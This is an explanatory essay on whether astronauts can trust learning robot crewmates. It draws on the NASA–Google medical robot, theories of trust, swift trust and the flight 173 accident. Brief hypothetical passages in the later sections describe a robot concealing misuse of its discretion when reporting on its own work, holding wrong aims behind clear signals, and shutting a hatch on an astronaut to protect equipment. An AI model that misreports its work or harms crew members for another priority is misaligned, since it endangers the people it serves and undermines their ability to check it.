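# Trusting robots that learn as crewmates: comparison with human crew, and what trust in autonomous agents requires

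## What a robot crewmate is, and what the question asks

A robot crewmate is a robot that has its own role in a small team and whose work partly determines the safety of the others. For example, a crew of four might be several months into a flight to Mars when one of them wakes with severe back pain, possibly from a kidney stone. The medical officer wants an ultrasound scan but does not want to leave him, and the other two are busy with a failing pump at the far end of the ship. A radio message to a doctor on Earth could take 22 minutes to arrive, and the reply could take another 22. So she tells the robot to find the ultrasound equipment, bring it and get it ready, and she turns back to her patient.

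The pump is invented, but the rest follows an example in ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026), which describes a robot that NASA is developing with Google Public Sector, Google's arm for government customers. There, the robot fetches and prepares the scanner, while a human medical officer still reads the images and decides on treatment. The delay is real. Jim Kelly, a Google vice president for the public sector, puts the longest round trip at 44 minutes in TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor*, and PYMNTS's *NASA and Google Test AI ‘Space Doctor’* attributes the one-way figure of 22 minutes to a NASA report on communication delay.

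The pump matters, though, because there is no spare person on board to watch the robot work. The medical officer depends on the robot and cannot check it until it comes back. Members of a small crew depend on each other in roughly the same way for much of the day.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

NASA quotes Shaun Azimi, who leads the Dexterous Robotics Team at its Johnson Space Center in Houston, as wanting to build "highly capable, reliable, and trustworthy robots". He does not define "trustworthy", and people often use it as a warmer word for "reliable".

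Reliance is acting in a way that succeeds only if another person or machine performs. When the medical officer stays with her patient, she relies on the robot, because her plan fails unless it brings the scanner. An observer could see this on a cabin camera without knowing anything about her state of mind.

Trust is an attitude of accepting dependence on another in a matter where one could be harmed, while expecting the other to do what is needed. She may send the robot without worrying, or she may send it because there is nobody else to send, half expecting to have to go herself in five minutes. The camera would show the same conduct in both cases, but she trusts the robot only in the first. She can also trust the robot without relying on it, for example if she goes herself because she is passing the locker anyway.

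Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot that make trust in it well placed. For this errand, they would include picking the right case out of several similar ones, avoiding collisions with people on the way, and promptly reporting that the scanner is missing instead of bringing back something else. Her confidence in the robot doesn't change any of these. So a crew that uses its robot every day has shown that it relies on the robot, but not that it trusts the robot, let alone that the robot deserves trust.

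In machine learning, a training process uses examples or trial and error to derive the rule that turns camera images into arm movements, so engineers do not write the rule by hand. What a test can show then depends heavily on what happens after training.

Engineers build a learned system by machine learning and then freeze it, so its behaviour rule does not change in use. If the robot in the scene is a learned system, it looks for the scanner in month seven with the same rule that engineers tested before launch, though it may still fail in surroundings unlike those in the tests. A learning system keeps changing its behaviour rule from experience while in use. If the robot is a learning system, it might have adjusted its grip after every bag it has handled since departure. It could well be better at the job by now, but its rule is no longer quite the one that engineers tested.

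Google's robot looks more like a learned system, judging by Infobae's *Google y la NASA desarrollan un robot* (2026). Google trains the models on its cloud computers and has the robot practise complex movements in simulation before it touches real objects. The finished models can then run on small, low-power local computers, without a permanent link to servers on Earth. The robot could still learn on board, since a model can run locally and update itself, and whether it will do so needs to be settled before it flies.

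### Tool, assistant, crewmate

Whether the medical officer is using equipment or relying on a colleague depends on the robot's role, how far others rely on it without checking its work, and what it has the authority to decide.

A tool has no role apart from its user's. The two-armed surgical robot in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* is a clear case. It was aboard the International Space Station and its operators were at a control centre on the ground, with a gap of two-thirds to three-quarters of a second between their action and the robot's. The operators depended on the arms and the radio link, but the decisions were theirs. On the way to Mars the same command could arrive 22 minutes late, and the surgeon would wait as long again to see what it had done. A tool of that kind needs its operator on board. (Near the Moon the case is less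 clear-cut: PYMNTS gives a one-way lag of three to 14 seconds, which makes remote control awkward but perhaps not hopeless for slow work.)

An assistant works out how to do a task it is given, then hands over a result that a person can check before anything important depends on it. NASA and Google already have one in software, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. Google Cloud describes it as a proof of concept for helping astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms when they can't contact doctors on Earth. The robot grew out of the same project. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, assessed the software on three simulated cases. Jacobs reports in *NASA and Google developed an AI medical assistant to keep astronauts healthy* that its diagnostic accuracy was 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. Flank pain is a typical symptom of a kidney stone, so the software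 did worst on a case close to the complaint in the scene. That may be tolerable for an assistant, but only if the person reading its suggestion is competent to reject it.

A crewmate has a standing role, and the others act on its work without checking it first. It also needs some authority within that role. A robot sent for the scanner has to decide which way to go around an obstacle, whether to stop when someone drifts into its path, and whether to interrupt the medical officer if the locker is empty. It doesn't need authority over the treatment to be a crewmate, and neither does the flight engineer working on the pump.

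The makers of the NASA and Google robot describe it as an assistant. According to Kelly, quoted in TechRadar, the aim is a robot that carries out tasks on simple voice instructions, "under the astronauts’ direct supervision and command". ICT&health reports that the researchers also hope to cut the crew's workload and leave more time for science. These aims conflict, because an astronaut who is directly supervising a robot is not doing science. The crew will probably supervise the robot least when they are busiest, which is also when it is most useful. A robot designed as an assistant could then end up in a crewmate's position without anyone having decided to put it there.

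### Where things stand in late 2026

No such robot is ready to fly. TechRadar reports that Google calls the work a proof of concept, with early laboratory demonstrations complete but no confirmed, fully integrated machine for use in space. Dagens PS's *Google och NASA utvecklar robotläkare för rymden* reports that there is no finished unit approved for spaceflight. NASA's Human Research Program, the robotics team at Johnson and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) are partners in the work. Google is adapting JPL's navigation technology to help the robot move about and locate equipment. The team has used MuJoCo, a physics simulator from Google DeepMind, to assess how the robot moves and handles objects.

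In initial laboratory trials, the robot located and moved a medical bag in 85% of attempts, Kelly said. This is the only published performance figure, and it comes from Google. NASA has declined to provide detailed information about the project, according to TechRadar.

TechRadar doesn't say how many trials the 85% success rate is based on, and a small test would leave the underlying rate much less certain than a large one. If the attempts were independent and alike, the usual 95% interval for that rate would run from about 64% to 95% for 17 successes in 20 attempts, and from about 79% to 89% for 170 in 200. Even taken at face value, 85% means that roughly one errand in seven fails. Some failures are worse than others. A robot that reports at once that it cannot find the bag delays the medical officer by a few minutes. One that brings the wrong bag, or gets stuck out of sight, sets her back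 further, because she has been counting on it in the meantime.

TechRadar does not name the model that drives the NASA robot. A robot that obeys spoken instructions must connect words and camera images to movement, and a vision-language-action model does this directly by turning instructions and images into motor commands. Google's Gemini Robotics is a model of this type, as Buntz (2025) explains in *Google brings Gemini 2.0’s multimodal capabilities to robotics*. Since Google is the partner and voice control is the goal, such a model would be the natural choice for the NASA robot.

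Google's newer robotics work suggests that 85% is an early figure that later robots can exceed. In a pilot project at Mercedes-Benz, robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts into trays with a 96% success rate, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The two percentages should not be compared as a measure of progress, because sorting parts on a factory floor is repetitive work in a place that people can arrange to suit the robot.

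A spacecraft cabin is a difficult place for a robot to work, and NASA studies that difficulty on the ground at the Integrated Mobile Evaluation Testbed for Robotics Operations (iMETRO). The facility, at Johnson Space Center, has mock-ups of spacecraft and habitats, resident robots, simulation software and an outdoor rock yard. NASA reports that in one test there, software from the company PickNik enabled a robotic arm to recognise a spacecraft hatch, turn the latch, grasp the handle and open the door, then move cargo bags between the hatch and a bin. A NASA intern used the facility to develop software to let a common commercial arm and camera inspect and maintain a cold-storage freezer like those on the space station.

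A NASA project poster gives the reasons for this work. Crew time is scarce, logistics and maintenance take up part of it, and putting mobile, dexterous robots into spaces built for people "presents many unknowns and challenges". The poster also describes a plan to imitate lunar conditions in a later demonstration by adding signal delay and limiting bandwidth. Outside groups can now test robots in a simulated version of the iMETRO facility, which NASA and Rice University released as open-source software in 2026 (Natarajan, 2026, *Rice and NASA launch world's first open-source remote space robotics simulator*). All of this work is aimed at robots under human supervision, so a good result at iMETRO is evidence mainly about robot assistants and only indirectly about robot crewmates.

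Robots have been used on the International Space Station for years, but experience with them is still limited. Robonaut 2, which NASA calls the first humanoid robot in space, took part in technology demonstrations there for seven years. *Robot cube explores the International Space Station* (Gohd, 2026) reports that three Astrobees, free-flying cubes about the size of a toaster, have been on the station since 2019 and help with chores, observation and experiments. *Using AI to Control a Robot on the International Space Station* (Mobility Engineering, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers have used a robot on the station to show that machine-learning-based control can work there.

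Another Astrobee experiment shows how cautiously engineers have relied on such controllers. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) flew the robot with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good results. They kept the standard controller in reserve, and the software would switch back to it if errors in position or orientation exceeded set bounds, as one of the team explains in GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL demonstrates first reinforcement learning robot control in space*. The researchers relied on the learned controller for the manoeuvre, but the fallback meant they did not have to trust it very far. The medical officer has a fallback too, since she can fetch the scanner herself, but she would have to leave her patient to do it.

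### Three questions, and what "the same degree" means

The question of whether astronauts can trust a robot may mean one of three things. The first is whether astronauts do trust it, or would. This is a psychological question, which researchers can study by asking crews how they feel and watching what they hand over. The second is whether astronauts would be right to trust it, which depends on the robot and the evidence about it. The 85% figure is relevant here, though it doesn't measure anyone's attitude. The third is whether "trust" is the right word at all, which no number of trials with a medical bag would settle. Perhaps trust only makes sense towards someone who can care about us or take on an obligation, and a robot is something we rely on, as a climber relies on a rope.

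Whether a crew likes a robot, whether it will use the robot, whether the robot is safe to depend on, and whether a machine can be trusted at all are separate questions, and confusing them leads to bad arguments. A crew can grow fond of a robot that is not safe to depend on, and can refuse to use one that is. Even if nobody can, strictly speaking, trust a machine, it does not follow that astronauts should not depend on one. They already depend on hatches and air pumps for their lives without considering whether the equipment has good intentions.

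The phrase "to the same degree as a trained human" is similarly loose. It can mean that the medical officer feels as much at ease when the robot goes to the locker as she would if the flight engineer went. It can mean that she is as willing to depend on the robot, which would show in, for instance, whether she gives it the same errands and checks the results no more often. Or it can mean that the grounds for trust are equally good, so that the evidence that the robot will do what is needed is as strong as the evidence that the engineer will.

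These need not agree. She might feel far warmer towards the engineer and still send whichever of the two is free. She might also treat them alike when her grounds for relying on each are very different, which is dangerous because neither her feelings nor her conduct would reveal the difference. Safety depends on whether her grounds are equally good. The grounds can differ in kind, but they must concern the same task. Thousands of recorded trials might support dependence on a robot as well as years of shared training support dependence on a colleague. The robot is probably still well short of a trained astronaut at fetching a bag in a laboratory, where one would expect the astronaut to succeed nearly every time. There is no figure for comparing how well they notice that the patient has got worse in the meantime.

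## What trust in a human crew member rests on

On a quieter day, the medical officer might send the flight engineer for the scanner instead of the robot. She would have no success rate for him, because nobody has counted how often he brings the right bag, but she would still have good reasons to expect him to return with the scanner.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) give an influential account of such reasons in their management paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. They reviewed 23 earlier accounts of what leads people to trust, one of which listed ten separate conditions, and argued that three qualities explain most of it.

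Ability is skill within a particular domain, so the medical officer might trust the engineer to repair a pump but not to give an injection. Benevolence is a wish to do her good that goes beyond self-interest, as when a mentor helps a junior colleague without being obliged or rewarded. Integrity means that he keeps to principles she finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since a man who always puts himself first is also consistent. She doesn't observe these qualities directly but infers them from what he does and what others tell her, so she can reason well and still trust the wrong person.

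Her trust also depends on how readily she trusts people in general, and Mayer and colleagues expect this disposition to matter most before she knows anything about him. Her disposition and her three judgements together produce a level of trust, and she takes the risk if that trust is greater than the risk she sees in the situation. The outcome then changes her view of his ability, benevolence or integrity, and she starts from the new view next time. Of the three judgements, integrity should matter most early on, because she can judge it from his reputation and a little observation, whereas finding out whether he cares about her takes longer.

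The model can't predict whether she will hand over a particular job, because it has no units and no rule for adding skill to goodwill or weighing the total against a risk. The article also offers proposals rather than experimental results, and it covers one person's trust in another, not the mutual trust that a crew of four needs. The model works better as a checklist, because a highly skilled engineer who hides his mistakes is dangerous, and so is a devoted one who can't read a pressure gauge. For a robot, a trial with a medical bag measures ability at that one task but not the other two qualities.

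### What a crew has to go on

Much of the evidence about a crew member exists before the crew meets. NASA (2025) picked ten astronaut candidates from more than 8,000 applicants, and has recruited only 370 since 1959. The candidates' records are better evidence than the acceptance rate, which proves little alone because it depends on how many unsuitable people applied. Four of the ten are test pilot school graduates with more than 2,000 flight hours each, and another was a Navy undersea medical officer. Colleagues have already seen these people work in jobs where mistakes can kill.

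The candidates then train for nearly two years before they are eligible for a spaceflight. The course includes robotics, space medicine, survival on land and water, simulated spacewalks and flying in high-performance jets. It teaches skills and lets future crewmates see how the others behave when they are tired, cold or wrong. Licensing serves a similar purpose in aviation, where pilots have to pass regular checks to keep flying.

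Examiners can test a person on only a sample of the tasks that might come up because people have long experience of which human skills go together. Someone who can land a jet in a crosswind, for example, can almost certainly find a labelled bag in a locker. That assumption isn't safe for a learned system, whose skill at one task may be a poor guide to its skill at the next. Mayer and colleagues warn that even a judgement of a person's ability may not carry over to a dissimilar task.

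Shared danger gives the engineer a reason to repair the pump properly whatever he feels about his crewmates, because he breathes the same air. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when their motives coincide, and that may be all that is happening here. It is still a strong reason to rely on him, and the crew doesn't have that reason to rely on a robot that needs no air.

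Months in the same cabin can also show whether a crew member cares about the others. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes "strain tests", in which one member gives up time or other resources to help another, which strengthens trust. An engineer who stays up all night with a sick crewmate passes such a test. A robot that did the same would give up only some battery charge, so its help would probably be weaker evidence that it cares.

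A common language depends partly on vocabulary, and NASA's candidates study a foreign language as part of their training. It also depends on mutual knowledge and shared assumptions, which the National Academies call "common ground". When the medical officer asks for the scanner, the engineer knows which scanner she means, that the patient is in pain, and that a missing probe is worth an interruption. Without common ground, the medical officer would have to explain every errand in full, and fetching the scanner herself might be quicker.

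Crew members also check each other's work. One reads out a procedure while another carries out the step, or a second person looks at a valve before anyone opens it. Good crews both trust and check each other, though philosophers disagree about whether the two are compatible. However, Mayer and colleagues point out that under strong controls, people may attribute a colleague's good conduct to the controls and learn nothing about the colleague. Making checks routine reduces this problem a little, because nobody has to take a check personally when everyone's work is checked.

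Finally, a human crew member can be punished. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whose account Mayer and colleagues reviewed, counts a credible threat of punishment among the foundations of trust. An engineer who signs for a pump inspection he never made could lose his career, and investigators could ask him why he did it. The threat is weaker on the way to Mars, where nobody can dismiss him or send him home. Fear of blame can also tempt people to hide mistakes. Punishing a robot would achieve nothing, so any sanction would have to fall on the people responsible for it.

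### Trust between strangers

Astronauts have years to get to know each other, but airline crew members may have only an hour. They depend on each other for their lives on their first day together, before anyone has had a chance to earn trust. *Setting the tone* (Zijlstra, 2016) describes an observational study of 18 aviation crews whose members had generally not worked together before, and refers to earlier research in which such teams settled into stable patterns of interaction very quickly.

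Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, call this swift trust. In their account, people in temporary teams first relate to each other by role and get to know the person later. They proposed that trust develops faster when people deal with each other as holders of roles, and that blurred roles or inconsistent behaviour reduce it. Roderick Kramer, one of the originators of the idea, later wrote that people's trust is less in the person than in "the system of expertise that produces and maintains role-appropriate behavior" (quoted in *Swift trust*, Thompson's 2014 review for Canada's defence research agency).

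A first officer who has just met her captain therefore has grounds to trust him. An airline hired him, instructors trained him, examiners tested him, and a regulator can take away his licence. She probably hasn't checked any of this herself, but she trusts the institutions to have done so, and she knows what they require because she had to meet much the same requirements.

Swift trust has limits that matter for a spacecraft, because it works best when people depend on each other moderately. When dependence and risk are both very high, Meyerson and colleagues thought, there is "too little data for too high stakes". Thompson also doubts that a six-month deployment is short enough to count as temporary. Swift trust might get a Mars crew through its first week of training, but by launch the crew members should be relying on what they know of each other.

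First impressions based on a person's role can also be wrong. Thompson reports on interviews with Canadian soldiers and civilians who worked together in the Afghanistan mission. Some soldiers assumed that their civilian colleagues lacked expertise because they were young, and the civilians felt they had to prove themselves before anyone listened. People can also trust a colleague too much, because under time pressure they tend to look for evidence that confirms their first impression.

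This kind of error could lead a crew to trust a robot because it joins them as a "medical assistant". The title carries expectations that come from human medical assistants, who have been assessed by schools, examiners and employers with long experience of judging humans. A manufacturer can quickly give a robot the same title, and the crew would then be trusting the judgment of institutions that had never dealt with anything like the robot.

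### Flight 173 and the duty to speak up

None of these grounds justifies trusting a human crew blindly. On 28 December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its crew found a problem with the landing gear. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report, *United Air Lines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, N8082U, Portland, Oregon, December 28, 1978* (1979), the aircraft stayed southeast of the airport at low altitude for about an hour while the crew worked on the gear and prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing. The engines then ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

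The crew could easily have calculated how long their fuel would last. Code 7700 (2019), an aviation site, reproduces the investigators' estimates that the plane had about 13,332 pounds of fuel at the start of the delay and burned about 13,209 pounds an hour, which gave the crew roughly 61 minutes. The crew did not have these exact figures, but they could have made their own estimate using the fuel gauges and a clock.

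The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the captain failed to monitor the fuel properly and to respond properly to a crew member's advisories about it, because he was preoccupied with the landing gear and preparations for an emergency. It also found a contributing cause: the other two members of the flight crew either did not fully grasp how critical the fuel state was or did not get their concern across to the captain.

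The NTSB's wording leaves open whether crew members failed to grasp the danger or understood it but mentioned it too mildly to help. Only the first is a misjudgment of the situation, but the two can look much alike to the captain.

There were good reasons to trust this crew. Its three members had passed an airline's selection, held licences, spoke the same professional language and could check each other. They also shared the danger fully, and the flight engineer was among the dead. The danger gave all three a motive to watch the fuel, but that motive did not keep their attention on it, and they were mostly focused on the landing gear.

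Flying's *A Watershed Event* treats the flight 173 accident as a turning point for cockpit communication and decision-making. Airlines responded to such accidents with crew resource management, which trains crews to use every person and every source of information in the cockpit. A junior officer who sees a problem has to name it, propose what to do, and persist until the captain gives a real answer. The captain has to invite such challenges and deal with them. *Safety Pilot Landmark Accident*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, draws the same lesson from flight 173, that some things "need to be said with assertiveness", however many people are in the crew.

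Crew members trust each other to give and accept reminders, even though they know that anyone can make a mistake. A first officer knows her captain may forget the fuel, but she expects him to listen when she reminds him, and he expects her to do so. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The superior's reaction is entirely predictable, so nobody will risk bringing bad news.

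### What a machine would need to join the team

A robot crewmate would have to take part in this on both sides, by raising alarms that a preoccupied human cannot easily ignore and by accepting correction. Gary Klein and colleagues describe what this requires in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They start from a "basic compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards a joint goal, maintain common ground, and tell the others if one can no longer do one's part. A machine that joins a team has to be able to keep that agreement.

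The other nine challenges make the demand more specific. The machine needs a workable model of what its partners intend, and the partners must be able to predict one another. People must be able to direct the machine. It has to make its state and intentions obvious to them and read the same signals from them. It must be able to negotiate over goals when circumstances change, and let others revise its plans. It has to help manage attention, interrupting the medical officer for an empty locker but not for a low battery that can wait. For the help to be worth having, every member also has to limit the effort that coordination requires of the others.

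The list appeals to engineers because nothing on it requires a robot to have feelings. Human crews don't always meet its requirements. On flight 173, for example, nobody managed the captain's attention. But the list concerns coordination more than goodwill, so a robot could signal its intentions perfectly and still have the wrong ones.

In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass used research on human teams to assess whether robots have what a successful teammate needs, and doubted that they do. They argued that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, the internal pictures people use to predict how a task or a colleague will behave. People might therefore find robots untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Groom and Nass recommended considering other ways to organise groups of humans and robots.

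Later experiments give this some support. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviews a simulated emergency task in which all-AI teams performed best, all-human teams came second, and mixed human-AI teams performed worst. Members of the all-human teams also had a stronger shared understanding of the work than members of the mixed teams did. So the AI was competent at the task, and the trouble came from combining it with people.

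In another study in the same review, participants who believed they had an AI teammate reported that communication was hard and that the team struggled to form a shared understanding, but the teammate was in fact a human. At least some of the difficulty therefore came from what people expected of a machine, and experience might change those expectations. Schmutz and colleagues add that many of the AI "team members" in experiments are really tools, so those experiments may not test teamwork.

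The demand for humanlike mental models also looks too strict. The National Academies mention teams of humans and animals, which work without shared mental models or a shared means of communication. A search dog knows nothing of the rescue plan, but its handler can still rely on it to follow a scent. The dog has a narrow job, though, and the handler does most of the interpreting, so the dog is more like an assistant than a crewmate. Groom and Nass's point about the self is harder to answer, because a human colleague has a reputation to protect and can feel bound by a promise, and better conversation would not give a robot either of these.

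A robot can't supply all the human grounds of trust in their original form, but most of them have a possible substitute.

| Ground of trust in a human | What it gives the crew | What a robot would have to offer in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Colleagues with a record of sound work under pressure | Tests strict enough to reject weak versions |
| Training and licensing | Skills that usually extend to similar tasks | Trials of each task in conditions like those on board |
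| Shared danger | A personal motive to do the job properly | Evidence about the aims that its training produced |
| Goodwill | Help that costs the helper something | No clear equivalent; at best, a consistent priority for the crew's safety |
| Common language | Short requests that a colleague understands in full | A grasp of context, and questions when it is unsure |
| Cross-checking and challenge | A second chance to catch an error | Warnings that persist until someone answers, and acceptance of correction |
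| Blame and sanction | A reason to take care, and someone who can explain a failure | A maker or operator who answers for it |
| Role and institutions | Grounds for trust on the first day | An independent body competent to judge robots in that role |

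## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Among the reasons to trust a human colleague, goodwill is the one for which a robot has no clear substitute. Some philosophers therefore hold that a crew can rely on a robot but cannot trust it, however well it works.

If trust is simply an attitude of confidently accepting dependence, the medical officer can trust the robot, but she can also trust an air pump. Most philosophers who write about trust want a definition that separates the pump from the flight engineer. They define trust as reliance plus "some extra factor", a phrase that *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) takes from Carolyn McLeod's survey of the debate. These philosophers disagree about what the factor is, and a robot crewmate comes closer to meeting some proposals than others.

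### What trust might add to reliance

Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves relying on another's goodwill. She imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him not to want them harmed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

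A learning robot doesn't meet this condition, as far as anyone can tell. Training may make it move carefully around people, as goodwill would. But Baier contrasts goodwill with "dependable habits", and careful movement learned in training looks like a habit in her sense. Further learning on board would change the robot's habits without giving anyone a reason to think it had begun to wish the crew well.

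Another part of Baier's account fits a robot crewmate much better. She holds that trusting people means letting them look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. A parent who sends a child to post a letter trusts him to bring it home if the mailbox is sealed, instead of leaving it on the ledge. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. The robot at the locker needs the same sense of limits. If the scanner's case has broken, it has to decide whether to bring the loose parts, and it shouldn't reorganise the locker while there.

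Giving someone discretion also creates the risk that they will misuse it, hide the misuse and go on being trusted. A pump poses no such risk, but a robot that reports on its own work might, depending on what aims its training has given it.

Trust may not require goodwill even between people. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Many later accounts replace goodwill with responsiveness. In Karen Jones's version, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. Engineers could build something similar into a robot, which might register that the medical officer had begun to prepare her patient and move the errand up its list. It is hard to say whether the robot would then be treating her dependence as a reason or merely as an input. Jones had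 earlier ruled machines out. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she wrote that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted, but by "artificial" she had in mind firms and government bodies.

Russell Hardin's account of trust also depends on motives. On his account, the medical officer trusts the engineer if she believes that he counts her interests among his own because they are hers. Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) quotes Hardin's remark that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. A learning robot differs somewhat from that automaton, because nobody writes its behaviour rule by hand. But to count the medical officer's interests among its own, it would need to have interests, and learning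 to grip bags better doesn't obviously give it any.

Katherine Hawley (2014) argues that trusting people means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. When the robot answers "I'll bring the scanner", it sounds like a promise, but an engineer who said the same thing and came back without it would owe the medical officer an explanation. The robot can produce an explanation but doesn't owe her one. Its makers can commit to how it performs, so they may meet Hawley's condition even though the robot doesn't.

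Hawley's account also separates distrust from the absence of trust. The medical officer need not distrust the robot with injections if nobody has proposed that it give them.

Richard Holton (1994) argued that trust differs from reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. She relies on the other from a "participant stance", ready to feel betrayed if he lets her down. A crew member could easily come to feel that way about a robot after six months in the same cabin. That is enough for trust if only her psychology matters, but not if the feeling must also be warranted, since it makes little sense to hold a grudge against something that could not have owed her anything.

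Holton also thought that people can decide to trust before they have the evidence, as when they drop backwards into their colleagues' arms in a trust fall. Nguyen replies that people do trust falls because they don't yet trust each other. Similarly, a medical officer who sends the robot on its first errand to see whether it comes back doesn't yet trust it.

### Trusting a rope

Experienced climbers may well inspect their ropes before they start, but they don't think about them while they climb. Nguyen regards this as trust in a full sense. On his account, to trust something to do a job is to have an unquestioning attitude about whether it will. The climber is disposed to take for granted that the rope will hold, and to turn aside questions about whether she should. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can override them.

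Beginning climbers often can't trust a rope in this way, even when they have good evidence that it is sound. Nguyen describes a training method from Arno Ilgner in which beginners climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off, repeatedly, until they are bored. They rely on the rope from the first jump, but they come to trust it when they no longer think about it.

A robot can satisfy this account, because the account requires nothing of the robot's mind. After 200 errands, the medical officer might send the robot and turn back to her patient without thinking about the locker again. She could do this with a learning system too, though she would have more reason to keep asking questions about it. Nguyen points out that a climber with an old rope cares less about the manufacturer's intentions than about what has happened to that particular rope. A robot that has been adjusting its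 grip for seven months has also changed with use, though it may have improved.

Nguyen thinks people are describing something real when they say they were betrayed by their memory, or by the ground in an earthquake. This is his answer to the usual objection that an object can't betray anyone. They had made the thing part of their own functioning, and it stopped working that way. A car whose steering fails provokes a sharper reaction than a collapsed bookshelf because the driver had been acting through the car. The reaction doesn't depend on the car having done wrong. A robot crewmate's work is built into everyone else's plans, so a crew would probably react to its failure more as they would to failed steering than to a collapsed bookshelf.

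Other philosophers have questioned whether trust applies only to people. Jonathan Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really do trust ladders. Annalisa Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, senses, objects and surroundings that comes before any justified belief. But trusting a ladder need not be the same as trusting a friend. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside forms that involve goodwill or commitment.

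People who trust in this way don't check at the moment of use, so their trust is only as safe as the evidence that came before it. In a popular version of the argument for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen calls the open channels that trust creates "enormously efficient – and dangerous".

### The argument that machines can only be relied on

Hatherley begins with two people who depend on someone else. Stan, a burglar, has noticed that Jane leaves home at nine every Monday, and his plan depends on her doing it again. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will find some way to relieve his pain. Both men rely on another person, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. Hatherley argues that a patient's relation to medical AI is like Stan's in the respect that matters. His argument can be set out in four steps:

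1. Trust takes more than reliance. The trusted party must have the right kind of motive towards the person who trusts, or an obligation for whose breach others could blame it.
2. Only a being with agency of its own can have such a motive or bear such an obligation.
3. An AI system has no agency of that kind.
4. Therefore people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

The accounts of Baier, Hardin and Jones support the first step's claim about motives. For the claim about obligation, Hatherley draws on Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen, who distinguish predicting that someone will do something from judging that they ought to. Hatherley says trusting an AI system would be like trusting the sun to rise. If the system misses a disease and the patient dies, people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the system.

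Mark Ryan reaches the same conclusion in *In AI We Trust* (2020), arguing that AI has no emotions and can't be held responsible. He accepts that AI can be trusted if trust is just a rational bet, but he regards such bets as reliance. Some critics go further and call trust in AI a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) cite Ori Freiman's 2023 article for this charge and explain the reasoning, which is that machines don't take part in the social and moral life in which people recognise one another and can betray one another. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" shortly before the group published its guidelines on the subject. He suspected companies of using the phrase for "ethics washing".

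Most opponents reject the first step, that every kind of trust needs a special motive or a moral obligation. Others still link trust to obligation but reject the second step, because they think a thing without a mind can be subject to norms. Few reject the third step, which would mean claiming that present robots care about people or can deserve blame.

The first step is the weakest. Hatherley supports it by surveying familiar accounts of trust, and a survey can't show that there are no others. (Nguyen's article, for instance, appeared later.) He also confines the argument to trust between persons and sets aside trust in institutions, which is much of the basis a first officer has for trusting a captain she first meets an hour before take-off. The argument works well for the kind of trust that an engineer earns by sitting up all night with a sick crewmate, but it doesn't show that this is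 the only kind.

Hatherley's practical worry holds even if the first step of his argument fails. If a machine becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients who trust their doctors will in fact be depending on the machine. On the spacecraft, the man with back pain trusts the medical officer to diagnose him. If she passes on the software's diagnosis because its record is better than hers, her concern for him plays no part in the judgment he most needed her to make.

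### Replies that make room for machines

The comparison with the sun overlooks that a robot, like a pump, is faulty if it fails to do what it is for, whereas the sun would not be faulty if it failed to rise. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp build on this difference in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023). They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. On this view, a robot whose function includes fetching medical equipment is trustworthy in that respect if it is disposed to fetch it, even if it has no feelings.

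This also provides a standard for a learning robot. If its grip has drifted over seven months until it drops the scanner, the drift is a fault and not just a change, because the robot's function has stayed the same. But a machine can perform its function well and still be bad for the people around it. A robot whose function was to protect equipment above all else would be functioning well if it shut a hatch on an astronaut to save a freezer. The crew can be right to trust a robot only if protecting them is part of its function.

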